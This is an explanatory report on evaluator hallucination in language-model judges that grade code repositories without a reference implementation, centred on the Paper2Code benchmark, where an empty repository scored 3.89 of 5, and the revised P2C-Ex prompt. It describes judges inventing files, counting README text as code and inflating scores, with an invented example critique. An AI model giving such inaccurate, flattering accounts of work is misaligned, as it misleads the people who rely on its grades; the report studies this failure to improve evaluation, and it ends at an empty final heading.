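# Evaluator hallucination in language-model judges that grade code without a reference implementation

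## How a language model grades code when there is no reference implementation

Large language models now grade code as well as write it. A model that does this is called a judge, and what it grades, which may be one function, a patch or a whole repository with its documentation, is called the artefact. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) counted 42 studies of such judges in software engineering up to August 2025, 27 of them on generated code. Often there is no correct version of the program to compare with the artefact. The judge then has only the task description and the artefact, and it sometimes gives credit for code that does not exist. *HIRAS* (Hong, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on AI agents that reproduce published experiments, named this failure evaluator hallucination.

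### Running, comparing and reading

The most direct way to grade a program is to run it on test cases and check the output. Benchmarks usually report the result as pass@k, the share of tasks for which at least one of k attempts passes the tests. But Tong and Zhang (2024) point out in *CODEJUDGE* that many tasks come with no tests, or with too few to catch unusual inputs, and that for a job such as web scraping the tester must first build stand-ins for the outside components that the code calls. Configuring an environment in which the code will run also takes work, as He and colleagues note. This is a serious obstacle with machine-learning repositories. When Hong and colleagues executed the ones their agents had written, some runs failed during environment set-up or while downloading a model or dataset.

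Even when tests exist, they can be poor. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues inspected CoderEval, a benchmark of 230 Java and 230 Python problems, before using it in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025). In 59 problems, the benchmark's own solution failed the tests. In nine of the remaining Java problems, a function with an empty body passed the tests, and in 17 more, a function that only returned a default value such as null or zero passed.

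A second way is to compare the submission with a reference implementation, a trusted solution that usually comes from the original authors. Older metrics measure the overlap between the two texts, which penalises submissions that solve the problem differently. Tong and Zhang give an example in which the task is to sort the letters inside each word of a sentence. A faulty program that never joined the sorted letters back into words scored 0.779 on BLEU, a metric borrowed from machine translation, while a correct program written with an explicit loop scored 0.231. In the rest of the report, reference-based grading means grading by a language model with the reference in its prompt. The model can allow for such differences of style, but it still needs a reference. *Paper2Code* (Seo, Baek and colleagues, 2025) found that on average only 19.5% of the papers accepted at leading machine-learning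 conferences in 2024 came with code, and a generated implementation would be most useful for the papers without it.

In reference-free grading, the judge checks the submission against the task description alone. Lacking a reference can make a language model less accurate, as Tong and Zhang found using GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge. On introductory programming problems, it correctly classified submissions as correct or incorrect 80.56% of the time with a reference and 73.13% without. On BigCodeBench, a set of more practical tasks that call many libraries, accuracy fell from 74.56% to 54.56%. The reference did not always help. On a collection of short snippets that developers had scored for usefulness, the judge agreed with the developers better without it, perhaps because it had given weight to differences from the reference that did not matter.

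### What the judge receives and returns

He and colleagues define a judge as a function. With J standing for the judge, it reads

J(T, C, X, R) → (Y, E, F)

T is the type of evaluation (scoring one candidate, comparing two, or ranking several), C is the criteria, X is the item being judged, and R is the reference. Y is the result, E is an explanation, and F is feedback for improving the item. R, E and F are optional, and reference-free grading leaves out R. E matters a good deal for evaluator hallucination.

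The prompt for grading a single function is short. One that Crupi and colleagues tried contained the function's description, its signature (the line that gives its name and inputs) and the candidate code. The judge had to return 0 or 1 and a rationale.

When the code is a repository, a program joins its files into one long text and places it in the judge's prompt with the scoring instructions and the task description, which may be an entire research paper. Under the Paper2Code protocol, the judge returns a score from 1 to 5 and a list of critiques, each with a severity level. The judge prompt in *SA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reproducing papers, includes the rule "Score the implementation, not the paper text or the repo README" and an instruction to give low scores where the evidence is mostly stubs and placeholders.

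In this basic setup, the judge reads the README and the code as a single stream of text and does not run anything. No program checks the judge's critique against the files before the score goes into the results.

### Evaluator hallucination

From here on, evaluator hallucination means a statement by the judge about the artefact that the artefact contradicts or does not support, and that affects the grade. The last condition excludes trivial errors, such as misspelling a file name in passing. Hong and colleagues found two forms of evaluator hallucination when they gave a judge repositories that were empty or held only configuration and documentation files. The judge inferred code files that did not exist, or it mistook documentation for implemented code. *HalluJudge* (2026) deals with a similar problem in code review, where a model's comments on a change can be "ungrounded in the actual code".

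An invented example makes the two forms easier to see. Suppose a paper describes an image classifier, and a faithful implementation needs a data loader, a model and a trainer. The submitted repository looks like this:

```
README.md       "Loads and normalises the images, defines the
                 two-layer classifier, and trains it for 50
                 epochs with early stopping."

model.py         a complete, working two-layer classifier

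data_loader.py   def load_images(path):
                     pass
```

In Python, `pass` means "do nothing", so the loading function is empty. The code also has no trainer. A judge that hallucinates might return the four statements below with a score of 4 out of 5. Both the example and the critique are hypothetical.

| Statement in the invented critique | What the repository holds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
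| "model.py implements the two-layer classifier from the paper." | A working two-layer classifier | True |
| "data_loader.py reads the images and normalises them." | An empty function; only the README mentions normalising | **False**: documentation counted as code |
| "train.py trains for 50 epochs and stops early when validation loss levels off." | No train.py, and no training code in any other file | **False**: invented file |
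| "The only shortcoming is the lack of a fixed random seed." | Two of the three required parts are missing | **False**: depends on the two errors above |

The forms can overlap. The file train.py does not exist, but the 50 epochs and the early stopping come from the README. The last statement names no file and is probably the most harmful, because it makes a repository with one working part out of three look nearly finished.

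### Errors that resemble it

A judge can give a wrong grade without hallucinating, by misreading logic that is in the code. For example, model.py might shuffle its inputs before the first layer, and the judge might write that it shuffles them afterwards. Crupi and colleagues counted the two errors separately when they examined why judges had rejected correct functions, sampling 15 such cases for each of eight models. In 33% of the cases, the judge hallucinated, either criticising statements that appeared nowhere in the function or complaining that a requirement was missing when the code met it. In another 19%, the judge misunderstood the code. Several of the eight models were small and poor at the task, so these percentages are weak evidence about a strong judge's errors.

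These results do show that hallucination can lower a grade as well as raise it. The same study attributed wrong acceptances mainly to overlooked bugs (37%), missing context (32%) and ambiguous task descriptions (27%), and did not mention hallucination among the causes. Hong and colleagues instead found false statements that raised scores. The direction may differ because a function of a few lines leaves little room to imagine a missing part, whereas a repository has whole files that should be there.

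It is sometimes hard to tell whether a judge misread the code or invented something that is not there, and early work did not distinguish the two. In 2024, Tong and Zhang examined 600 wrong verdicts from their own method, CodeJudge, many of them on competition-level problems. They attributed 52.83% to wrong analysis of the code's logic, 26.42% to misidentified task requirements, and 20.75% to demands for error handling that the task did not call for. Their example of the first category is a judge crediting the code with logic it did not contain, but the category also includes logic that the judge misread. Only invented logic counts as evaluator hallucination, so hallucinations in this category account for at most 52.83% of the errors. The judges were GPT-3.5-Turbo and open models of the Llama family, all far weaker than current models, so the percentages should not be taken as estimates for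 current judges.

General leniency is harder to separate from hallucination because both inflate grades. A judge might correctly report that data_loader.py is empty and the trainer is missing, yet still award a 4, which is too high, because the model code is good. *PaperCompiler* (Liu, Pham and Yoon, 2026) reports that reference-free scores bunched near the top of the scale, which could happen without judges inventing any files. It also warns that such grading can reward "surface-complete" repositories, which look finished but need not match the authors' implementation.

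In an older case, Tong and Zhang tested ICE-Score, a 2024 method that asks a language model for a score from 0 to 4, on the letter-sorting task. Without a reference, it gave 2.0 to a function with an empty body, the same score it gave to the nearly correct program. With a reference, the empty function got 0. The model may have imagined a body from the function's name, or it may just have been generous. A score without an explanation doesn't show which happened, so a high average alone never establishes hallucination. Someone has to check the critique against the files, or grade an artefact so empty that any credit must be unfounded.

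Hallucination by the model that wrote the code is a separate subject with a larger literature. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2024) sorts these hallucinations into code that conflicts with the requirements, code that is inconsistent with itself, and code that relies on false knowledge. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tests what models do when a user requests code for something that does not exist, such as a package never published on npm, the main JavaScript package registry. If model.py imported a nonexistent package, the error would belong to the model that wrote the file, and a judge that reported it would be correct.

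The judge also made errors in the same experiment. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, had to label each response as a hallucination, a refusal or a correct answer, using a memo that stated the facts. Some responses were blank because the tested model had spent its whole output allowance on reasoning. When the memo described the task as impossible, the judge often labelled these blank responses as refusals, even though the model had never said it was declining. The researchers added a fixed rule that catches blank responses before the judge sees them.

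### Measuring how well a judge does

Studies of judges compare their scores with something more trustworthy, such as test results, human ratings or reference-based scores. The commonest measure is the Pearson correlation. For pairs of scores x and y with means x̄ and ȳ,

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

The Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1 and equals 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. The Spearman correlation is the same calculation on ranks instead of scores, so it equals 1 whenever the items are in the same order in both sets of scores.

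Neither correlation detects inflated scores. If four repositories have reference-based scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a reference-free judge gives them 3, 3.5, 4 and 4.5, both correlations are a perfect 1. Yet the score gap, the reference-free score minus the reference-based one, averages 1.25 points, and the worst repository has moved from the bottom of the scale to the middle. Subtracting the means in the formula removes any constant added to every score, and the denominator removes the effect of stretching or squeezing the scale. Something similar happened in one comparison by Seo and colleagues, where their system averaged 3.66 when graded with a reference and 4.55 without one, while its average rank against two simpler variants was 1.08 both times. Such a judge can still pick the better of two repositories, but its scores are not reliable evidence that either one is good.

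When the verdict is yes or no, the usual measures are precision and recall. If the aim is to catch faulty code, precision is the share of flagged items that are faulty, and recall is the share of faulty items that the judge flags. In the Java tests by Crupi and colleagues, GPT-4-turbo, their best judge, accepted half of the faulty functions, so its recall for faults was 50%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall; *HalluJudge* reports an F1 of 0.85 for detecting ungrounded review comments.

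AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, applies when a judge gives graded scores to items that are either good or bad. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen good item scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, counting ties as half. Random scoring gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not detect scores that are uniformly too high.

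Checking the average error as well would expose the inflation, but the average can also mislead. Crupi and colleagues give the example of a judge that rejects five correct programs and accepts five faulty ones. All ten verdicts are wrong, but the average error is zero because the errors cancel out.

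## Paper2Code: a grading protocol whose scores came out too high

Hong and colleagues found evaluator hallucination while using Paper2CodeBench, a benchmark of 90 machine-learning papers that a system must turn into code repositories. Seo and colleagues presented the benchmark at ICLR 2026, together with PaperCoder, their system for the task. They had good reason to trust their reference-free grading protocol, since its scores agreed well with human experts' rankings.

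### The 90 papers

Seo and colleagues chose the papers from those accepted in 2024 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences. They kept papers whose authors had released code of fewer than 70,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads), so that a whole repository would fit into a prompt. GPT-4o then graded the remaining repositories, and the 30 highest-scoring from each conference went into the benchmark.

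PaperCoder receives only the paper. It plans the repository, writes an analysis of each planned file, and then generates the files one at a time. The authors' released code is the reference implementation for grading.

In reference-free grading, the authors' own repositories averaged between 4.80 and 4.84 out of 5 at the three conferences. A language model had already selected these repositories as the best when the papers were chosen, so high scores from another model are unsurprising.

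### The two prompts

Because every paper in the benchmark has released code, Seo and colleagues could grade each generated repository with and without the reference. The judge was o3-mini-high, which is OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from January 2025, set to its highest reasoning effort. Hong and colleagues reprint both prompts in full. The reference-free one runs in this order:

1. **The task.** The judge will get a research paper "along with its corresponding code repository", and must rate the repository on one metric and write a critique.
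2. **The scale.** The metric is correctness, meaning how accurately the repository implements the paper's concepts, methodology and algorithms. A 1 means that it does not correctly implement the core concepts, a 3 that some core components are right but there are notable errors, and a 5 that everything important is there and accurate.
3. **Six steps.** The judge should identify the key aspects of the paper, examine the repository, look for errors and missing steps, write a critique that names the affected files and functions, assess completeness, and assign a score.
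4. **Severity levels.** A missing or wrong main algorithm is a high-severity fault. Faults in the training loop or the data preprocessing are medium, and matters such as a different random seed or an inaccurate evaluation metric are low.
5. **The output format.** An example shows a list of critiques, each with a file name, a function name, a severity level and a comment, followed by the score.
6. **The material.** The text of the paper comes first and the text of the repository second.
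7. **A closing request** for the critiques and a single whole number from 1 to 5, with no other commentary.

The judge scores each repository eight times with the same prompt, and the final score is the average. In a sample run that Seo and colleagues publish with their code, eight reference-based evaluations of one repository cost only 16 cents.

No formula connects the critiques to the score. The severity levels guide the judge, but it can report a high-severity fault and still return a 4.

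The reference-based prompt has the same scale, severity levels and format, but it includes the authors' code (the "gold repository") between the paper and the submission. It also adds a step in which the judge studies how the gold repository implements each key aspect. Every critique must then pair a file and function in the gold repository with a file and function in the submission. If the gold repository is too long for the prompt, a model first selects the most relevant files, and the judge compares the submission only with those.

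The reference-free prompt contains very little about the repository as a whole. Each file's name appears above its contents, but the prompt includes no file count, directory tree or statement that the text below is the complete repository. It includes an instruction to make sure that all critical components are implemented, but no rule against counting a README's description as an implementation and no instruction for an empty repository. If the repository is empty, the heading "Code Repository:" has nothing under it, although the opening sentence describes the input as including a repository that corresponds to the paper. A reference supplies some of the missing information indirectly, because the judge has a list of real functions and must look for a counterpart to each.

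The format also makes hallucinations hard to see. It asks for a critique of "each identified issue", so the judge can list faults without explaining why it gave credit. If the judge hallucinates a complete training script, the only sign in the output may be that the critique doesn't list the script as missing. The judge would name an invented file only if it criticised some detail of that file.

### Agreement with people and with a second judge

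Seo and colleagues tested their judge against people who knew the papers well. For each of 21 further papers, they split ten generated repositories into three groups and asked the paper's first author to rank the repositories within each group. Neutral labels hid which system had written each repository. The task took about 45 minutes per paper.

The scores from o3-mini-high correlated with the human results at 0.73 without a reference and 0.78 with one. With GPT-4o as the judge, the correlations were 0.71 and 0.74. Across the benchmark, the two protocols' scores correlated at 0.79. PaperCoder's code was written by an OpenAI model, and an OpenAI judge might favour it. Seo and colleagues therefore had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash grade 30 randomly chosen papers, and its scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.73 with those of o3-mini-high. They concluded that reference-free grading could work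 as a "standalone metric to assess the code quality".

These correlations are respectable, and they support using the judge to decide which of two ordinary repositories is better. But a correlation doesn't show whether the scores are too high or too low. The human data couldn't show this either, because the authors who judged the repositories had only ranked them. Seo and colleagues then converted the ranks into scores, giving 5 to the top repository in a group of three, 3 to the middle one and 1 to the last.

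In the group that compared PaperCoder with two simpler methods, PaperCoder averaged 4.55 from the reference-free judge and 4.60 from the humans. The human score shows only that the humans usually ranked PaperCoder first, which they could have done even if all three repositories had been poor. The close match between the two scores therefore doesn't confirm that PaperCoder's repositories were nearly perfect.

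The agreement with Gemini has a different weakness, because two judges that share a bias will agree even when both are wrong. The comparisons with people covered only repositories that a system had generated from a paper. Nobody had yet checked how the judge would score a repository that contained no code.

Language-model judges of code are known to sometimes rank programs well but score them too high or too low. *Benchmarking Code LLM-as-a-Judge via Constrained Perturbation and Calibration* (2025) compared judges' scores with known correct ones using the earth mover's distance, which measures how far scores must shift to turn one distribution into the other. The language-model judges ranked programs better than older rule-based metrics did, but their scores were further from the correct ones, with distances of 0.752 to 1.555 compared with 0.232 to 0.522 for the rule-based metrics. The judges'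 scores in that study were too low, so language models do not always overrate code.

At least one conclusion in the Paper2Code paper did depend on how high the scores were. PaperCoder's repositories averaged 4.73 to 4.77 in reference-free grading, which was not statistically significantly different from the scores for the original authors' repositories. Seo and colleagues took this as a sign that the generated code was close to the original code in quality. But PaperCoder's repositories had 7 files on average, while the original authors' had 28, and PaperCoder's scores were about a point lower, at 3.68 to 3.83, when the prompt included the reference code.

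Only 4 of the 90 generated repositories ran without debugging. However, 51 of the failures came from missing dependencies or failed imports, which are usually easy to fix and reveal little about whether the method is right. Seo and colleagues debugged five repositories by hand and had to change 0.81% of the lines on average.

### An empty repository scores 3.89

Hong and colleagues used the benchmark to compare PaperCoder and AutoReproduce with their own system, HiRAS, in which manager agents supervise other agents that plan, write and run the code. They used two open models to write the code, Qwen3-Coder-480B and DeepSeek-v3.1-Terminus. With DeepSeek, HiRAS beat PaperCoder by 1.39 points in reference-based grading but by only 0.04 points in reference-free grading.

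To find out why, they had o3-mini-high grade three artificial submissions: an empty repository, one with only the documentation and configuration files from the authors' repository (such as .md and .yaml files), and the authors' complete repository. The table gives the results of Hong and colleagues, with the score gap added.

| Repository | Reference-based | Reference-free | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
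| Empty | 1.57 | 3.89 | 2.32 |
| Documentation and configuration only | 1.62 | 4.67 | 3.05 |
| Authors' complete code | – | 4.75 | – |
| PaperCoder with Qwen3 | 1.83 | 2.97 | 1.14 |
| AutoReproduce with Qwen3 | 2.45 | 3.03 | 0.58 |
| HiRAS with Qwen3 | 2.45 | 3.15 | 0.70 |
| PaperCoder with DeepSeek | 2.25 | 4.38 | 2.13 |
| AutoReproduce with DeepSeek | 2.51 | 3.59 | 1.08 |
| HiRAS with DeepSeek | 3.64 | 4.42 | 0.78 |

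They concluded that the reference-free metric "systematically overestimates repository quality". The artificial submissions show that it can also rank repositories in badly wrong order. The empty repository outscored all three systems that used Qwen3 and one that used DeepSeek. The repository with no program code outscored every generated repository and came within 0.08 points of the authors' complete code.

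This was the first sign that the correlations reported by Seo and colleagues would not hold for every kind of submission. Hong and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.423 between the two protocols, far below the earlier 0.79. Their figure matches a calculation on just the nine averages in the table, with the authors' code counted as a 5 in the reference-based column. Leaving out the three artificial submissions raises the correlation to about 0.61, so they account for part of the drop, but the remaining six averages are too few to say much about the rest.

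Hong and colleagues blamed the high scores on evaluator hallucination, saying that the judge invented files and counted documentation as code. They did not print any of the judge's critiques, name any of the invented files, or report how often either error occurred.

The averages do set a lower limit on how often the judge gave unfounded credit. Every score is a whole number from 1 to 5, and an empty repository deserves a 1. Suppose that a share p of the scores were above 1. The average is then highest if all of those were 5s, which gives

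1 × (1 − p) + 5 × p ≥ 3.89, and so p ≥ 0.72

At least 72% of the scores for the empty repository were therefore too high. By the same reasoning, at least 44% of them were a 4 or a 5, as were at least 83% of the scores for the documentation-only repository. The judge usually scored such submissions too high, so a few outliers cannot explain the results.

A high score for an empty repository is a hallucination even if the judge's critiques contain no false statement about the code. The judge might have returned a 5 with an empty list of critiques because there was no code to find faults in. But the scale defines a 4 as meaning that the repository "correctly implements the key components and methodology", so a score of 4 or higher is itself a false statement about an empty repository.

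Hong and colleagues say little about why the judge invents files. Their remedy, a revised prompt with a file count, a directory tree and stricter instructions, implies that it lacked basic facts about the repository. The documentation-only case suggests more specifically that the judge inferred the missing scripts from the README files. Those files came from repositories that contained working code, and authors write such files to explain how to use that code. The inference was therefore sensible, and wrong only because the experimenters had removed the scripts.

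In this experiment, o3-mini-high gave all of the Paper2Code grades. Hong and colleagues also used ChatGPT-4o-mini as a judge, but on a different benchmark, PaperBench, where the judge works through a detailed rubric for each paper. They did not test any other model on the empty repository with the Paper2Code prompt. The finding is therefore solid for one model, now almost two years old, but it is unclear how many other judges have the same fault.

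### How much of the gap is hallucination?

The artificial submissions show that the judge hallucinates when there is no code, but hallucination may not explain the score gap for real repositories. HiRAS with DeepSeek, for example, got 4.42 without a reference and 3.64 with one. Calling the whole 0.78-point difference inflation assumes that 3.64 is the right score.

The reference-based judge could be too harsh. It is prompted to critique "each mismatch or deviation" from the authors' code, but a submission can deviate from that code and still implement the paper correctly. The prompt classes changes such as a different weight initialisation as low severity, but the judge must still decide whether an unfamiliar design is a valid alternative or a mistake. Judges in other settings do reject correct work. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a test in which twelve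 current models reviewed hardware designs written in Verilog. The models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct designs, while all but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty ones.

The authors' code can also differ from their paper. *SciCoQA* (2026) collected 92 discrepancies between papers and code, affecting 72 papers, from GitHub issues and published reproduction attempts. Because it collected known problems, it does not show how common such discrepancies are. *ReproBridge* (2026) used AI agents to search released code for places where it contradicts an explicit statement in the paper and recorded 238 findings, which people have not yet validated. In one, the paper gives a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ but the code uses 10⁻³. A generated repository that followed this paper would differ from the reference, and a reference-based judge could mark it down for the difference.

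Sometimes, though, the reference-based judge scores lower because it has more information. *Position* (2026), a paper on reproducibility in research, points out that page limits force authors to leave out details that appear only in their code. For example, one repository that Seo and colleagues ran by hand executed successfully, but a model inside it failed to train as intended, probably because PaperCoder had specified the loss function incorrectly. They attributed the error to the paper's overly simple description of the loss. A judge with only that description could correctly find that the code matched it and still give an undeservedly high score, because of missing information rather than hallucination.

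Hallucination alone does not easily explain the pattern of the gaps. Seo and colleagues also ran PaperCoder with three small open models, which produced poor repositories. Their reference-based scores ranged from 1.47 to 2.05, and their reference-free scores were similarly low, from 1.62 to 2.31. The gaps were 0.15 to 0.31 points, compared with 0.89 for the much better repositories written by o3-mini-high. If the judge habitually filled in missing parts, it should have raised the scores of the weakest repositories most. However, the largest gap for generated code in the table above was 2.13 points, for PaperCoder with DeepSeek, which had a reference-based score of only 2.25. We would expect such a gap if the judge had credited a good deal of missing code, but someone would have to check the critiques against the files to confirm this.

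There is some evidence that the reference-based scores are the better guide. Hong and colleagues asked three experts to assess repositories for 30 of the ICLR papers. The experts' assessments correlated with one another at 0.82, with the reference-based scores at 0.77, and with the original reference-free scores at 0.50. (The paper mislabels the row with the last figure "Ref-Based", but the row's position above the revised prompts shows that these are the reference-free scores.) The reference-based judge wasn't especially strict either. It gave the empty repository an average of 1.57, so at least 14% of its scores for that repository were above the minimum.

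But this is again a correlation, so it cannot show whether 3.64 or 4.42 is more accurate. The experts' average scores would help to decide if they used the same 1 to 5 scale, but the paper reports only how well the assessments correlate. A more direct test is to give the judge the missing facts about the repository and see how much the gap closes. For PaperCoder's repositories, it hardly closed. Liu and colleagues obtained averages of 4.562 with the original reference-free prompt, 4.535 with the revised one and 3.647 with the reference.

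## Paper2Code-Extra: adding the file count, the directory tree and stricter instructions

Hong and colleagues wrote a revised prompt called Paper2Code-Extra, or P2C-Ex. It keeps the original scale, output format and most of the instructions, and adds facts about the repository and rules about missing code. The judge still has no reference implementation and does not run the code. Hong and colleagues reported much larger reductions in inflated scores than Liu and colleagues later did.

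### What changed in the prompt

Paper2Code-Extra adds a line with the total number of files after the paper, then a directory tree listing the folders and file names. The contents of the repository's files follow, as in the original prompt.

The instructions changed in four places:

- A new step called "Code verification" tells the judge to check that the repository contains code for every key component of the paper. The judge should look at completeness "holistically rather than limiting your review to existing files". It must name anything missing, including functions that only a README or configuration file describes, and treat such gaps as high-severity faults.
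- The example of a high-severity fault used to be a main algorithm that was missing or fundamentally wrong. It now includes one that exists only as "a descriptive note or plan without executable code".
- The sample critiques refer to the repository instead of one of its files, which makes it easier to criticise something that has no file.
- The closing request asks for critiques of the repository's "completeness and accuracy".

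The new rules partly conflict with the old ones. Under the added step, any gap that affects the method is a high-severity fault, but the severity list still gives "missing essential components in data processing" as an example of a medium-severity fault. An empty data loader fits both descriptions. P2C-Ex also keeps two weaknesses of the original prompt: the severity levels have no fixed effect on the score, and the judge does not have to cite where in the code it found the features it credits.

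The paper prints the whole prompt but does not define the file count, so anyone who adopts the prompt has to decide whether to include data files and hidden files. The project's GitHub repository, *Hierarchical Research Agent System (HiRAS)* by KOU-199024, has instructions for running the agents but no command for grading with P2C-Ex.

### What each addition can refute

For the invented repository with an empty data loader and no trainer, the new lines would read:

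```
File Count: 3
File Structure:
- README.md
- model.py
- data_loader.py
```

The invented critique of that repository contained three false statements. The table shows how each part of P2C-Ex relates to them. The table is based on reasoning about the prompt, not on an experiment.

| False statement | File count | Directory tree | New instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "train.py trains for 50 epochs and stops early when validation loss levels off." | Weak evidence against it | Contradicts it: no such file | Ask the judge to report missing components |
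| "data_loader.py reads the images and normalises them." | No help | No help: the file exists | Tell the judge to report functions that only the README describes |
| "The only shortcoming is the lack of a fixed random seed." | No help | Contradicts it in part, since train.py is missing | Make both gaps high-severity faults |

If the file count is zero, every statement that credits a file is false. A higher count only limits how many files can exist. To catch the invented train.py, the judge would have to add it to the three real files and notice that the total exceeds the count. Even then, the count would not show which of the four was invented.

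The directory tree is more useful than the file count because it lists file names, which show that train.py doesn't exist. But if the judge had written that model.py also contains the training loop, neither the count nor the tree would have contradicted it. The judge has to read model.py to find that it has no training code.

The tree might even do harm with data_loader.py, since seeing the file's name listed could lead a judge to think the loader is finished. Only the code shows that the function is empty, and judges sometimes give that too little weight. In *Evaluating Semantic and Quality-Aware Retrieval for Source Code Repositories* (2026), a language model that scored the quality of educational C code sometimes overrated trivial or empty functions.

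A list of file names also cannot show whether any code implements what a sentence in the README describes. The judge has to compare the README with the code, as the new instructions require. But the instructions add no facts about the repository, so they help only if the judge follows them and reads the code correctly.

A security experiment in *Wake 5* (2026) found a similar limit. AI agents reviewed a blockchain client with and without tools that looked up facts about the code's structure, such as where a function is defined and what calls it. Over 134 paired cases, these facts helped the agents reject false findings but did not help them discover real flaws. A judge of repositories has to do both, since it must reject the invented train.py and also notice a missing component that nobody has mentioned.

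### Scores under the revised prompt

Hong and colleagues tested P2C-Ex on the same nine kinds of submission, again with o3-mini-high as the judge. In the table, "+ count" is the original prompt with the file count, "+ tree" adds the directory tree to that, and P2C-Ex also adds the new instructions.

| Repository | Reference-based | Original | + count | + tree | P2C-Ex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1.57 | 3.89 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
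| Documentation and configuration only | 1.62 | 4.67 | 3.96 | 3.41 | 2.68 |
| Authors' complete code | – | 4.75 | 4.82 | 4.84 | 4.80 |
| PaperCoder with Qwen3 | 1.83 | 2.97 | 2.26 | 1.68 | 1.58 |
| AutoReproduce with Qwen3 | 2.45 | 3.03 | 2.74 | 2.31 | 2.09 |
| HiRAS with Qwen3 | 2.45 | 3.15 | 3.03 | 2.98 | 2.96 |
| PaperCoder with DeepSeek | 2.25 | 4.38 | 2.74 | 2.31 | 2.09 |
| AutoReproduce with DeepSeek | 2.51 | 3.59 | 3.60 | 3.58 | 3.59 |
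| HiRAS with DeepSeek | 3.64 | 4.42 | 3.94 | 3.88 | 3.86 |
| Correlation with reference-based scores | – | 0.423 | 0.724 | 0.797 | 0.862 |

The changes worked most clearly on the empty repository. Once the prompt gave a file count of zero, the average score fell from 3.89 to the minimum of 1.0, below the 1.57 from the judge that had a reference.

The authors' complete code did not lose points under P2C-Ex, even though asking a reviewer for more can make it reject good work. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, six recent models rejected 3.7% of correct short programs when they only had to give a verdict, and 5.9% when they also had to explain and fix any fault. But the authors' repositories are an easy test, because a language model had selected them for their quality. Their high scores don't show how P2C-Ex treats a correct repository with an unusual layout, such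 as one with all its code in a single file.

For the six generated sets of repositories, the average score gap fell from 1.07 points to 0.53 with the count, 0.27 with the tree and 0.17 with the instructions. The last figure is small partly because errors in opposite directions cancel out. P2C-Ex scored three of the six sets below their reference-based averages, while AutoReproduce with DeepSeek stayed 1.08 points above its average, the same gap as before the additions.

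The documentation-only repositories still scored far too high. Their average was 2.68, higher than the averages of three of the six generated sets. By the same kind of calculation as for the original prompt, at least 22% of their scores were 3 or higher, which credits some core components as correct.

### How far to trust the correlations

The rise in correlation from 0.423 to 0.862 depends heavily on the artificial submissions. The 0.423 and the three newer figures all match a correlation calculated from just the nine averages in the table. On the six generated sets alone, the correlation is 0.61 for the original prompt, 0.88 with the count, 0.84 with the tree and 0.82 for P2C-Ex. By this measure, the tree and the instructions brought no further improvement on generated code, although six averages are too few to distinguish figures this close.

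In the table, AutoReproduce with Qwen3 and PaperCoder with DeepSeek have identical scores under all three revised prompts (2.74, 2.31 and 2.09), even though their original scores were 1.35 points apart. The match could be a coincidence, but a copying error seems more likely. The same numbers appear in the preprint and the conference version.

If the AutoReproduce row is the wrong one, the correlation for the other five generated sets still rises, from 0.64 with the original prompt to 0.84 with P2C-Ex. If the PaperCoder row is the wrong one, the correlation for the other five falls from 0.93 to 0.81, but their average score gap still shrinks from 0.86 to 0.24 points. The evidence that P2C-Ex reduces inflation is therefore stronger than the evidence that it ranks generated repositories better.

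Two other results support better ranking. Hong and colleagues found that, across individual repositories rather than averages, the correlation with the reference-based scores rose from 0.42 to 0.83. The correlation with the human experts rose from 0.50 to 0.59 with the file count, 0.64 with the directory tree and 0.72 with the full P2C-Ex, close to the reference-based judge's 0.77. With only 30 papers, the individual steps are uncertain, but the overall rise is substantial.

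### Lower scores and fewer hallucinations

Hong and colleagues claim "significantly reduced hallucination in evaluation" in the paper's abstract, based on the scores and correlations above. They did not report how many false statements the critiques contained before and after the change, and they gave no significance test. The scores are sufficient evidence for the empty repository, but when a repository contains code, its score can fall for reasons other than reduced hallucination.

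P2C-Ex does not seem to have simply made the judge stricter about everything, since neither the authors' code nor AutoReproduce with DeepSeek lost points.

It is harder to rule out that the judge used size as a sign of quality. The count and the tree show the judge how large a repository is, and it might assume that a small one is incomplete without checking what is missing. For one paper from PaperBench, Hong and colleagues list the files in two repositories generated with DeepSeek, 8 in PaperCoder's and 17 in HiRAS's. On Paper2Code, adding the file count lowered PaperCoder's averages by 0.71 points with Qwen3 and 1.64 with DeepSeek, but HiRAS's by only 0.12 and 0.48. A bias against small repositories would produce this pattern, but so would a judge that correctly noticed that PaperCoder had left more out.

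Researchers could separate the two explanations by splitting the code of a PaperCoder repository into twice as many files without changing what it does, then grading both versions. If the version with more files scored higher, the judge would be responding to the file count.

### Metadata or instructions?

Hong and colleagues conclude that the count, the tree and the instructions each help to reduce hallucination, but they tested them in only one order. Adding the instructions to a prompt that already had the count and the tree raised the correlation by 0.065, but nobody tested the instructions without this metadata. Alone, they might have produced most of the improvement or very little of it, so the gain can't be divided between metadata and instructions. It is also unclear whether the count is worth including, since a complete tree already shows how many files there are.

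Dividing the gain between the metadata and the instructions would take four prompts: the original, one with only the metadata added, one with only the instructions added, and one with both. Only the instructions-only prompt is missing. Documentation-only repositories averaged 4.67 with the original prompt, 3.41 with the metadata and 2.68 with both. Adding the metadata therefore lowered their score by 1.26 points without the instructions. With the instructions, it would lower the score by s − 2.68, where s is the missing instructions-only average.

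- If s were 3.94, the metadata would lower the score by 1.26 points either way, and the two effects would simply add up.
- If s were 2.68, the metadata would be unnecessary for these repositories once the judge had the instructions.
- If s were above 3.94, the instructions would work better with the metadata, perhaps because the judge needs the list of files to follow them.

The instructions combine a specific warning about documentation with a general demand for thoroughness. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) offers a good model for testing the two separately. Its conservative and permissive prompts each add a single instruction to the neutral one, about how much evidence a judge needs before giving credit. A study of P2C-Ex could add the warning about documentation in one version and a general call for strictness in another. It should also check the critiques against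 the files and count the false statements.

### A practical recipe

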